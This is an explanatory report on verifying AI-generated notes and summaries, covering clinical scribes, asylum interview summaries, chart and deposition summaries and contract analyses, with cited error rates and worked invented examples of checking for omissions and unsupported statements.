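These figures are shares of products, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. They are still worrying, because the vendors generated the notes on their own premises and could have run a recording several times and picked the best result without anyone knowing. They only had to attest that they hadn't edited the notes. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score and had no pass mark, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

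### How human-written notes compare

An error rate for AI scribes means little without one for doctors, and few studies report both. The US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five standard visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the human notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, with average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for clinicians and 20.3 for AI scribes, according to The Hospitalist. For chest pain, epocrates gives scores of 42.2 for clinicians and 34.8 for AI scribes.

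These quality scores also reward organization and brevity, so a scribe can score well and still leave things out. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products used in Canada, rated all their notes good to excellent but found persistent omissions. Raters can also disagree: in an emergency-department study that Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same note on the original version of this scale barely correlated (r = 0.07). Still, noise is unlikely to explain a deficit in all five cases. A better objection is that the clinicians were writing from a recording, without other patients waiting.

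Researchers have also found many errors in human notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate of at least one error and four omissions per human-written note, which is no better than their own system's average, though the counting methods differ. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers reported hallucinations in 20% of physicians' notes and 31% of scribes' notes for the same visits. Anderson and colleagues cite rates from 4.8% to 71% for signed notes that doctors had dictated to speech-recognition software. Scribe drafts probably do contain more errors than notes that clinicians write carefully, but the evidence doesn't show how they compare with notes written at the end of a long clinic, or what errors remain after a doctor has corrected the draft. Anderson told Federal Practitioner, in an article that The Hospitalist carries, that nobody had studied the edited notes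 that enter the record.

### Findings that hold across methods

| Study | What it counted | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with a verified error | AI models; doctors checked samples | 31.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with each type of error | The treating doctors | 18% omissions, 11.5% hallucinations |
| Biro and colleagues | Notes with an error | Residents who had read the scripts | 70% |
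| Anderson and colleagues | Key facts missing or wrong | Researchers with a checklist | 26.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | Errors per case | Researchers with a checklist | 23.6 |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | Two doctors, with a senior clinician settling disputes | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
| Veterans Health Administration, in UW Medicine | Quality score per note | Blinded raters | Human notes higher in all five cases |
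| Auditor General of Ontario | Products with each type of error | Medical professionals | 9 of 20 fabricated, 12 wrong drug, 17 missed details |

A reviewer can reasonably expect a real error in at least one draft in four. The census gives about that rate even with a strict standard for what counts as an error and with invented identities and dates excluded. More lenient standards give much higher rates. There is less agreement about serious errors. The UC Davis doctors found them in about one note in twenty, while Anderson's checklist scoring found an average of three potentially harmful errors per note.

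Omissions were the most common type of error wherever clinicians or researchers judged the notes themselves, except in the census, largely because its standard was strict. Whether omissions make up three quarters or more of all errors depends on the method. At UC Davis, they were 64 of the 142 errors that doctors reported, or 45%.

Errors are also hard to predict from one draft to the next. All five of Anderson's scribes got a given fact right only 35.8% of the time. When Kernberg and colleagues ran each transcript through ChatGPT-4 three times, only 53% of the facts were correct in all three notes. A doctor who knows which errors one scribe tends to make can't assume that another will make the same ones, or that either will include a fact because it did last time.

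Errors most consistently involve medication. Medication and allergy errors together formed the largest group in the census. Medication was the most common subject of error in Anderson's simulated visits, and in Ontario more than half of the approved products got a prescribed drug wrong.

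## Checking a clinical note against the consultation

A doctor can check an AI scribe's note in five steps: choose the source to check against, write down the few facts the note must contain, look for each one in the draft, check the draft's riskiest statements against the source, then correct and sign the note. Separate studies support several of these steps, but none tested the whole sequence.

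### Choosing the source

The doctor may be able to check the note against a recording, a transcript, their own memory and the patient's existing chart. A recording is the best evidence of what people said, but it can't confirm what they did. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* checked emergency physicians' notes on 180 patients. The study used audiotape to establish which symptoms the doctor had covered, but it needed observers to establish what the doctor had examined.

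A transcript is easier to search than a recording, but it can be wrong. *For the record*, a review of scribes for dentists (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Systems also often mishear or drop "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question. Transcripts also leave out silences, according to Medical Economics (2026). A note that repeats a transcription error will match the transcript, so a doubtful number or yes-or-no answer needs checking against the audio.

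Clinicians can remember things nobody said aloud, such as how an abdomen felt, but their memory is patchy. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared transcripts of 49 visits by US veterans with the notes their clinicians had written themselves. Only 31 notes accurately reflected the issues the patient had raised. The chart has earlier results, doses and allergies, but not what changed today.

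Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, measured how much each source matters. They compared AI drafts of 3,000 real primary care visits with reference notes derived from the patients' records, and had a language model assign a cause to each missing fact. Only 14.9% of the missing facts were in the transcript and had been dropped by the drafting model. Another 32.9% existed only in the chart, and 32.0% were examination findings and vital signs that nobody had spoken aloud. (The model drafted from the transcript alone. A scribe with access to the chart should miss fewer of the chart facts.)

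A doctor who compares the note with every line of the transcript may still have to add examination findings that nobody said aloud. Saying findings aloud during the visit helps because it puts them in the recording. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests training users in how to speak and which words to use.

The same guidance lists questions for suppliers, including whether the user can review the transcript after the system drafts the note, and how long the product keeps the audio and transcript. If the product deletes both after drafting, the doctor can check the note only against memory and the chart, and should do so as soon as the patient leaves.

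### Listing the facts the note must contain

Before opening the draft, the doctor writes down what it must contain. For most consultations that means any allergy or bad reaction, any medicine started, stopped or changed, the diagnosis, the findings that influenced the decision, and what should make the patient come back. A complete list would be too long to write for every patient. Fox and colleagues extracted an average of about 25 to 33 core facts per consultation from their transcripts.

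The list has to come first because reading the draft can interfere with the doctor's own memory. Fox and colleagues found that language models caught more omissions when they checked a list of facts than when they were asked whether anything was missing. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and requiring a yes-or-no verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. Nobody has run that experiment on doctors, but it seems sensible to check the list one item at a time rather than glance at it and then read the note.

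A doctor who leaves notes until the end of the day can still write the list after each consultation. A few words per patient are enough, and by evening they will be more reliable than memory.

### Running the two checks

The doctor checks for coverage first, while their own account of the consultation is still independent of the draft. They check that each item on the list appears in the note where a later reader would look for it. An allergy that appears only in the middle of the history is easy for the next prescriber to miss, so it belongs in the allergy section too.

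The support check then concentrates on the fields where errors are most common or most harmful. The examples here come from the notes that Fox and colleagues examined:

- **Medicines and doses.** Do the name, strength, frequency and duration match what the doctor said? One doctor offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.
- **Allergies.** Did the patient report each one? Does "no known allergies" reflect an actual answer?
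- **Examination findings.** Did anyone examine the patient? One note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the observed measurements, and changed it to 13.7°C.
- **Diagnoses.** Did the doctor state the diagnosis, and as firmly as the note does?
- **Negations.** One patient reported inflamed knees, but the note had the patient denying swelling and redness.
- **Treatment and follow-up.** One doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note said the splint had been applied. Another doctor named sudden weight gain as a reason to call urgently, and the note attached it to the routine booking instruction.

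Checking only these fields is faster than going through the whole transcript, but the doctor needs the whole transcript to find facts that they have forgotten and the scribe has left out. Reading it all is worth the time when the history is long, the patient is new or the audio was poor. For a translated consultation, NHS England suggests that someone who understands the language may need to check the translation.

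The doctor needs to correct the note before it enters the record. Typing the corrections by hand is safer than asking the system to redraft. Cohen and colleagues tested a system that asked a simulated clinician one question at a time and updated the note after each answer. About 8% of the updates (689 of 9,088) left the note less complete, often because the system rewrote the text even though the answer had added nothing. A doctor who has the note redrafted needs to repeat both checks.

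### A worked telephone consultation

This invented call lasts ten minutes. The transcript is condensed:

| Time | What was said |
|---|---|
| 0:30 | The patient has had burning on passing urine for three days |
| 1:10 | It is her third infection since January |
| 2:20 | She has no fever or back pain and isn't pregnant |
| 4:00 | Trimethoprim, from a clinic abroad last summer, gave her hives |
| 5:30 | The doctor can't examine her by phone but thinks it is a bladder infection |
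| 6:40 | The doctor prescribes nitrofurantoin, 100 mg slow-release, twice a day for three days |
| 7:50 | She will bring in a urine sample tomorrow |
| 8:40 | She should call the same day if she has a fever, vomiting or back pain |

Before choosing the drug, the doctor looked at last month's kidney result on the screen, because nitrofurantoin is unsuitable for people with poor kidney function. The doctor didn't mention this aloud. The scribe produces this note:

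> Telephone consultation. Three days of burning on passing urine. No fever or back pain. Not pregnant. On examination, abdomen soft, no tenderness over the kidneys. Impression: bladder infection. Nitrofurantoin 100 mg slow-release twice daily for seven days. Urine sample sent. To call the same day if fever, vomiting or back pain.

The note reads well. An attentive reader may notice that a clinician cannot examine an abdomen by touch over the telephone, but seven days is an ordinary length for a course of antibiotics, and nothing else looks odd.

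Before opening the note, the doctor had listed four things: the reaction to trimethoprim, the kidney result, three days of nitrofurantoin, and when to call back. The table shows which errors each method finds if the doctor carries it out perfectly:

| Error in the note | Reading | Support check | Coverage check from the doctor's list | Coverage check from the whole transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
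| Trimethoprim reaction missing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invented examination | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seven days instead of three | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample "sent" when it is due tomorrow | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kidney result missing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Third infection since January missing | No | No | No | Yes |

If the doctor did only the support check, they would correct three errors and sign a note that left out the allergy. The reaction happened abroad, so the chart may not mention it either. If the infection doesn't clear, a colleague could well prescribe trimethoprim, a common alternative.

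The support check and the doctor's list together find five of the six errors. They miss the repeated infections, which might call for further tests or preventive treatment, because the patient mentioned them early and the doctor forgot. Reading the whole transcript can reveal the infections but not the kidney result, which is available only from the doctor's memory or the chart.

### Evidence from dictated notes

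The best evidence that comparing a note with the audio works predates AI scribes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two US health systems. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. To count the errors at each stage, the researchers replayed every recording at different speeds and made their own transcript.

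| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The number of clinically significant errors fell by 91% at the transcriptionist's stage, and the remainder fell by about half at the doctor's. The doctors saw only the errors that a professional had already missed, so the smaller drop doesn't prove that they were worse at checking. Some of the errors they saw were dangerous. One doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, so the signed note prescribed the drug every four hours whether or not the patient needed it.

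Most of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% came before the doctor saw the note, through corrections by a specialist with access to the recording. O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall as evidence that human review of AI-generated notes makes a meaningful difference, but the usual AI scribe workflow has no such specialist. The doctor's review is then the only one, and it starts from the uncorrected draft.

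Dictation is also easier to check. A dictated note should match the audio almost word for word, so someone who listens while reading does the support check and the coverage check at once. A scribe's note deliberately leaves out most of the conversation, so the checker has to decide whether each omission matters. Some speech-recognition errors are also easy to spot, such as "driving an Academy" for "driving a Camry", whereas a scribe's errors tend to fit their context. The 2016 software probably made more speech-recognition errors than current systems do, since mishearing accounted for only 0.8% of the missing facts in the audit by Cohen and colleagues. Comparing a scribe's note with the recording should still find errors that reading misses, but there is no good reason to expect a 91% reduction.

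### Links from the note to the transcript

Some products make the support check faster by linking the note to its source. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, users of its scribe can highlight any text in the note to see the matching transcript passage, then play the audio.

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested similar links on 20 people, mostly patients and family members rather than clinicians. The participants answered questions about medical notes that came with AI summaries. When a summary contained a hallucination relevant to the question, they answered correctly 12.5% of the time without links and 70% with them. With accurate summaries, the rate rose from 75% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions pointed readers towards the faulty passages, so the gain would probably be smaller for a doctor who doesn't know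 where to look.

A language model had also made the links, and clinicians judged only 129 of 159 completely correct. A link may lead to a passage on the right subject that doesn't support the statement, so the doctor still has to read the passage.

These links don't help find omissions, because they start from text in the note. In the worked example, the note has no sentence about trimethoprim to highlight. Abridge also offers a keyword search of the transcript. Searching for "allergic" or "trimethoprim" might find the reaction, but only if the doctor thinks to look for it.

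The prototype that Kambhamettu and colleagues built could also highlight every passage of the source that the summary reflected, when the reader held down a key. The unhighlighted passages are the possible omissions that a coverage check needs to examine. The researchers didn't test whether this helped readers find omissions. Much of a consultation transcript, including greetings and small talk, would stay unhighlighted, and the doctor would still have to pick out the important passages.

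### How the procedure fails in use

Doctors can stop checking notes but keep signing them, so the paperwork looks the same. In Zhou and colleagues' dictation study, transcriptionists marked words they couldn't make out with a row of question marks for the doctor to fill in. Of the 217 signed notes, 16 still contained these marks, and three of the missing words were clinically significant. Half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours, and one for 146 days, by which time the doctor could hardly have checked it from memory.

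AI scribes make this kind of neglect harder to see because they may fill a gap with an invented detail instead of marking it. The closest thing to a leftover question mark is a statement the signer should have known was impossible, such as a physical examination recorded in the note of a telephone call.

The list can also fail. A doctor who writes it after opening the draft tends to list what the draft contains. If the list becomes the same five headings for every patient, it will miss whatever is unusual about a particular patient. Doctors may also stop making the list once the scribe has been right for a few weeks. Fox and colleagues cite a UK medicines regulator workshop where delegates warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

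O'Kane and colleagues recommend keeping a log of errors that got past the clinician's review. A clinic that waits for such errors to surface will mainly hear about those that caused trouble. It could find more by having a colleague repeat both checks on a sample of signed notes, if it still has the recordings. NHS England allows organizations to keep recordings and transcripts after sign-off when they need them to monitor a tool's safety and accuracy.

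## Checking a summary of a long record: hospital charts, asylum interviews and depositions

A doctor checking an AI scribe's note can compare it with their memory of a short conversation. A caseworker deciding an asylum claim may have a 50-page transcript of an interview that a colleague conducted. A lawyer may have several hundred pages of a deposition, a witness's sworn testimony before trial. A reviewer who wasn't there has no memory to check against and can fully check for omissions only by reading the whole source, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

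The support check takes less time, because a one-page summary contains a limited number of statements. But it is quick only if the summary gives page references. Without them, the reviewer may have to search the whole transcript to confirm one sentence.

### The Home Office pilot

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has built a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation that uses a language model to condense interview transcripts. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of the tool in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used it and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged their own work on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. All the caseworkers came from the same two units, which the Home Office picked because they were available.

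Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summary had no references to the transcript. The designers had left these out of the pilot to keep the tool technically simple.

Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey about the tool after the first pilot, and the Home Office set aside the second survey because it had six replies. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. About six people (23%) weren't fully confident in it.

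### What the screening did to the result

Technical specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. This was a sensible precaution with real claims, but it meant the pilot couldn't test whether caseworkers notice a faulty summary.

It also limits the finding that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse. The Home Office based this finding on a sample of decisions, and its quality reviewers upheld a similar share in both groups. The result applies at most to summaries that a specialist has already approved.

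The 23 minutes do not include the specialists' time, which the evaluation does not report. If a specialist took as long to check a summary as an unaided caseworker took to review a transcript, the check would have taken three times as much time as the summary saved.

The 9% may also be too low, since specialists miss some faulty summaries. If they caught three quarters of them, the true rate was 12%, and about one in thirty summaries that reached caseworkers was still faulty.

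### From the pilot to live use

The tool went live on 27 April 2026. Earlier that month, an MP had asked for the error rates of the Home Office's AI tools. The responsible minister, Norris (2026), repeated the pilot's 9% and 23% in *Asylum*, although the 23% measures users' confidence rather than errors. Another MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris (2026) answered that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that the Home Office was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool in use. He didn't mention any screening of summaries before caseworkers see them.

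Home Office specialists have since checked 203 of the live summaries, between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article from an immigration-law news service. They reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those failed, which is 15% of the whole sample. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by a digital rights campaign group, concludes that the error rate is higher than in the pilot.

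That comparison is loose, because the two sets of specialists may have applied different criteria. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the criteria for the live sample from a freedom of information reply. A summary fails if the specialists find it useless for getting oriented in the case or score it low for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for that can't fail a summary by itself. The live figures may therefore undercount omissions, which the pilot's 9% explicitly included.

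A dedicated inbox for caseworkers to report bad summaries received seven reports in four months. Illingworth estimates that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in that time. If 15% of 70,000 summaries were unfit for use, that is about 10,000 bad summaries, or about 1,000 if the estimate is ten times too high. Some caseworkers probably noticed problems and didn't report them, but we would also expect so few reports if caseworkers can't recognize a faulty summary by reading it.

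### Can a caseworker read everything and still save time?

Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the group commissioned from barristers, argues that it is hard to see how AI summaries save the Home Office time if caseworkers must read the whole transcript to confirm each one. The barristers suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries instead. That would be a legal problem because the person deciding the claim must consider all material evidence, and processing by software alone doesn't meet that duty. According to the opinion, this problem doesn't arise if the caseworker reads everything.

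Illingworth makes the stronger claim that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

The Home Office defends the tool as an aid that cannot decide a claim, and says the duty to read all the evidence hasn't changed. In the pilot, caseworkers described the summary as a refresher that oriented them to the basis of the claim. None of those interviewed thought it had influenced their decisions.

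This defence is stronger than its critics allow, because a caseworker who returns to a case after some weeks might use the summary instead of rereading the transcript, and people read faster when they know the outline. The remaining 49 minutes would be enough to read a 50-page transcript at about a page a minute. But the evaluation doesn't report how much of each transcript caseworkers read, and people are poor judges of what influenced them. Caseworkers in the pilot may therefore have read the transcripts carefully or skipped material.

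Evidence from live use doesn't settle whether the tool speeds up the asylum system either. According to an Open Rights Group analysis reported by EIN, the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The fall doesn't support the claim that the tool speeds up the system, but many things besides the tool could explain it.

The legal opinion suggests several safeguards. One is an audit trail that records whether the caseworker opened the source. Another is to show the summary to the claimant, who knows what they said and could point out what is missing. The Home Office doesn't currently tell claimants that it uses the tool. Johari (2026) objects that caseworkers aren't shown where the summary departs from the claimant's account.

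The opinion also raises the question of why the tool writes a summary when it could label the transcript instead. An index entry might list the paragraphs where the claimant describes torture. An index can miss a paragraph, as a summary can, but a caseworker who follows it reads the claimant's own words.

### What clinicians found in chart summaries

Hospital doctors reviewing AI summaries of patients' charts also complain mainly about omissions. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians at UC San Diego Health to try a summary tool built into Epic's records software, using recent patient records in a test environment. The physicians left written comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by subject and counted 71 favourable remarks, 46 complaints about missing information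 and 5 complaints about fabricated or wrong information.

In one case, a note that the tool had summarized said the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, but the summary left this out. In another, a cardiology note recorded severe narrowing of a heart valve, which became "moderate" in the summary. (That is a misstatement rather than a fabrication.)

These numbers count what ten people noticed and chose to write down, though they are often quoted as error counts. Nobody compared all 147 summaries with the charts, so the study doesn't show what share had an omission. The ratio of 46 to 5 is also uncertain, because a convincing fabrication is easy to miss and some complaints about missing information reflect what physicians in a particular specialty want to see. Emergency and primary care physicians need different facts, but the tool gave the model the same instructions for both.

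Some of the missing information never reached the model. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), including its own output. One physician complained that this had restricted the summary to two notes. Current models can take in far longer records, which solves that problem, but they still have to choose what to include. The missing transplant assessment, for example, was in a note that the model had received.

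Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize the doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two emergency medicine residents independently compared every summary with its note, then settled their disagreements, with a senior physician's help if necessary. A third of the summaries had no errors, but 47% omitted relevant information, 42% contained fabrications and 10% contained misstatements.

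Fabrications were almost as common as omissions here, partly because the study used notes from which the hospital had removed identifying details. Of the 48 fabrications, 15 were GPT-4's guesses at the removed words. Another 11 were follow-up appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged, an error that could occur with any chart.

Most of the errors were minor, averaging 0.57 on a harm scale from 0 to 7. Only three scored 4 or more. GPT-4 filled one removed passage with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably due to a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. The omissions included the staff's activation of the hospital's stroke alert and a measurement of pressure inside the eye.

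The source notes in this study had a median length of about 800 words, which takes a few minutes to read, so the residents could do a full coverage check on all 100. A hospital stay with dozens of notes would take far longer to check, and the notes may contradict each other, a problem that a single note mostly avoids. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians rated 89.7% of AI chart summaries comprehensive but only 62.1% effective at bringing out ambiguous or inconsistent information. A reviewer who needs to know about contradictions should look for them in the source.

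### A fact list for depositions

If the coverage check is too long for a person, software can do part of it. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype for lawyers in the early stages of a lawsuit. It works in three steps:

1. A language model goes through the transcript and extracts every fact that makes sense on its own. The researchers call these facts *nuggets*. Each one comes with the page and line numbers that support it.
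2. A model compares the list with the summary and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing.
3. The model also checks the summary's own citations to the transcript, asking whether each cited passage is accurate and sufficient for the statement.

The lawyer sees the missing facts as a list and can click any of them to read the passage. The prototype supports both improving a single summary and choosing between two. When there are two, it highlights the facts that both summaries contain and those that only one contains.

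In the paper's example, a summary valued a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited testimony gave the amount but didn't mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who saw the same figure on the cited page could easily have accepted the sentence.

The researchers loaded the prototype with nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines. They don't report testing it with lawyers or measuring how many facts the model failed to extract, so the paper presents a design without showing that it works. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in summaries and reduced their editing time, but neither result shows that the experts caught more errors.

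The design has two weaknesses. If a fact is missing from both the model's list and the summary, the lawyer gets no warning. The list is also long, since it is meant to include every fact in thousands of lines. The researchers hope to let lawyers mark the vital facts, but someone would still have to decide which facts those are. OmitEHR, the hospital system by Lin and colleagues, instead learns which facts to rank highly from clinicians' past summaries.

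### A procedure for long sources

None of these studies tested a full procedure for the reviewer, but together they suggest one:

1. Before opening the summary, write down the questions it must answer. For an asylum claim, these include what the claimant fears, what has already happened to them, and how they explain any contradictions in their account. An anaesthetist reading a chart before an operation would ask about current medicines and earlier reactions to anaesthetics.
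2. Under each question, list the facts that would change the decision. Include facts that would count against the answer you expect, because you are less likely to look for those later.
3. Search the whole source for each fact, whether or not it appears in the summary. Try several words, since a claimant may say "held" or "taken" where a lawyer would say "detained". A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the fact is absent, and it may skip scanned pages altogether.
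4. Read the passages you find in full, with the questions and answers around them. Then read some pages that no search turned up, especially from the middle of the document, which language models tend to neglect.
5. Record what you searched for, which pages you read and which you didn't.

The extra pages in the fourth step are more useful for testing the summary as a whole than for finding one particular sentence. Someone who reads 10 randomly chosen pages of a 50-page transcript has a 20% chance of reading the page that contains the sentence. If several of the extra pages contain important facts that the summary lacks, the reviewer should stop relying on the summary and read the entire source.

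How much of the source a reviewer must read depends on the job. Kahl and colleagues consider a chart summary a reasonable starting point when time is short, but not a replacement for reviewing the chart. The Home Office's own rule requires asylum caseworkers to read everything, so for them the list of questions is a guide to what to look for while reading.

### A worked asylum interview

In this invented case, the interview has 140 questions and fills 50 pages. The claimant had earlier given a short screening interview on arrival. These are the answers that matter:

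| Question | What the claimant said |
|---|---|
| 14 | Police held him for four days in March 2024, after a demonstration |
| 22 | They beat the soles of his feet |
| 63 | At screening he said he had never been arrested, and that is true |
| 118 | At the first interview, the interpreter used a word that means "charged by a court", and nobody ever charged him |
| 131 | Police came to his parents' house in May 2024 to look for him |

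The tool produces this summary:

> The claimant states that police held him for four days in March 2024 after a demonstration and beat his feet. At screening he said he had never been arrested. When asked about this, he maintained that he had never been arrested. He fears further detention because police visited his parents' house in May 2024.

Every sentence in the summary passes a support check. But a caseworker who read only the summary would learn that the man says police held him, says he was never arrested, and offers no explanation when asked. The detention is the core of his claim, so doubts about it could lead to a refusal.

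The two statements are consistent if, as answer 118 indicates, the police held him without charge. The caseworker doesn't have to accept this explanation, and could ask another interpreter what the word means or find out which word the screening interpreter used. But they have to consider it, and a refusal because he gave no explanation would rest on a mistake of fact.

Page references wouldn't have helped, because they would lead only to questions 14, 22, 63 and 131. Searching for "arrest" or "screening" finds question 63 but not question 118, where the claimant used neither word. A caseworker who had listed "explanation for any contradiction" before starting would think about what such explanations usually involve and probably search for "interpreter" too, which would find the answer to question 118.

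After the search, the caseworker might record:

> Searched the full transcript for "arrest", "screening", "interpreter" and "charged". Read questions 10–30, 60–70 and 112–140 in full. Did not read the rest.

A supervisor could see from this record that the caseworker has found the explanation but must still read more than half of the interview before deciding the claim.

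## Checking a contract analysis for clauses it missed

When a contract analysis reports "no change-of-control clause found", either the contract has no such clause or it has one that the system overlooked. The wording is the same in both cases. If the system overlooked a clause, a company buying the business may learn of it after the sale, when a key supplier uses it to end the contract.

When a contract really does lack a clause, the omission can also be expensive. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites *Perini v. Greate Bay*, a US construction dispute in which the contract had no waiver of consequential damages. The resulting liability was $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract fee.

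A lawyer can check a clause that the analysis found by opening the quoted passage, but a finding that a clause is missing is the hardest line to verify because it points to no passage. Built-in safeguards have the same gap. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system for reviewing a company's documents before a sale. LEXI looks up each passage that the model quotes and highlights it on the source page. When the model answers "not_found", there is no passage to look up.

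### When "not found" means "could not look"

The system may also have lacked the page that contains the clause. "No" is then the wrong answer to whether the contract has that clause, because failing to find something shows that it is absent only if the search covered everything the question asks about. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, follow this rule. The models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of cases where the evidence was too incomplete to justify it. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to between 12% and 28%. Larger models may do better, but a lawyer shouldn't assume that a system will detect a missing schedule.

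*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what AI agents may do, recommends separate labels for a search that found nothing and a search that failed. A contract analysis could likewise say "not found in the documents supplied" when a search finds nothing and "Schedule 3 not supplied" when a search fails because that schedule is missing.

Even a correct "not found" is easy to misread. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested how three language models applied 58 scenarios to ten insurance contracts. The models' most common error was to report that a contract denied cover when it didn't address the scenario.

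### Where overlooked clauses are

Some clauses are split across sections. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describe a February 2025 comparison in which four legal AI products were asked to extract all text about disclaimers of warranties from a contract. The contract had three such clauses, and each product found only one or two. An incomplete answer like this is easy to accept because the row in the analysis contains a real quotation.

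A definition can change what a clause covers without changing the clause's wording. In one contract that Roy Choudhury and colleagues altered, "Content" originally included music, video and software. They narrowed the definition to text and images, which changed the effect of every clause that used the word. A clause might also forbid any "Transfer" without consent, while the definitions section says that "Transfer" includes a change in who controls the company. A system that looks only at the clause would miss this change-of-control restriction.

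Amendments can replace a clause or add one. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives a sample construction contract that requires Grade 25 concrete for permanent structures. A later amendment deletes that clause and requires Grade 30 waterproof concrete for underground ones. It also adds a rule for building retaining walls where the water table is high. An analysis of the original contract alone would quote the deleted clause, and would correctly report that the document has no rule about high water tables.

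LEXI doesn't yet match amendments to the agreements they change, though Hübers and colleagues plan to add this. It also chooses its questions based on the document's type. GPT-5.4 ranked the right type first for 98% of the documents in one set of about 75 and 95% in another. If the lawyer doesn't correct a wrong type, LEXI may leave out the question about a clause, and the analysis then won't mention that clause.

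### How often models overlook a clause

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models report a clause as missing when the contract contains it. It used the test portion of CUAD, a public collection of commercial contracts in which law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked 41 types of clause. The test portion has 102 contracts and more than 4,100 questions, about 30% of which have a matching clause. Each model received the full contract and one question at a time, with instructions to copy out the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause".

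The middle column below gives the published miss rates for all 19 models and settings. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy scores (F1 and F2).

| Model | Said "no related clause" when one existed | Returned text when no clause existed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 1.1% | about 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | about 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | about 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.2% | about 20% |
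| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | about 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 3.7% | about 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | about 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B | 10.0% | about 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | about 20% |
| Qwen3, ten versions and settings | 10.5% to 30.6% | about 6% to 14% |

(The paper's wording leaves open whether the miss rate is a share of all questions or only of those with a clause. It must be the latter. One Qwen3 version scored 30.6%, and as a share of all questions that would mean it had missed every clause in the test.)

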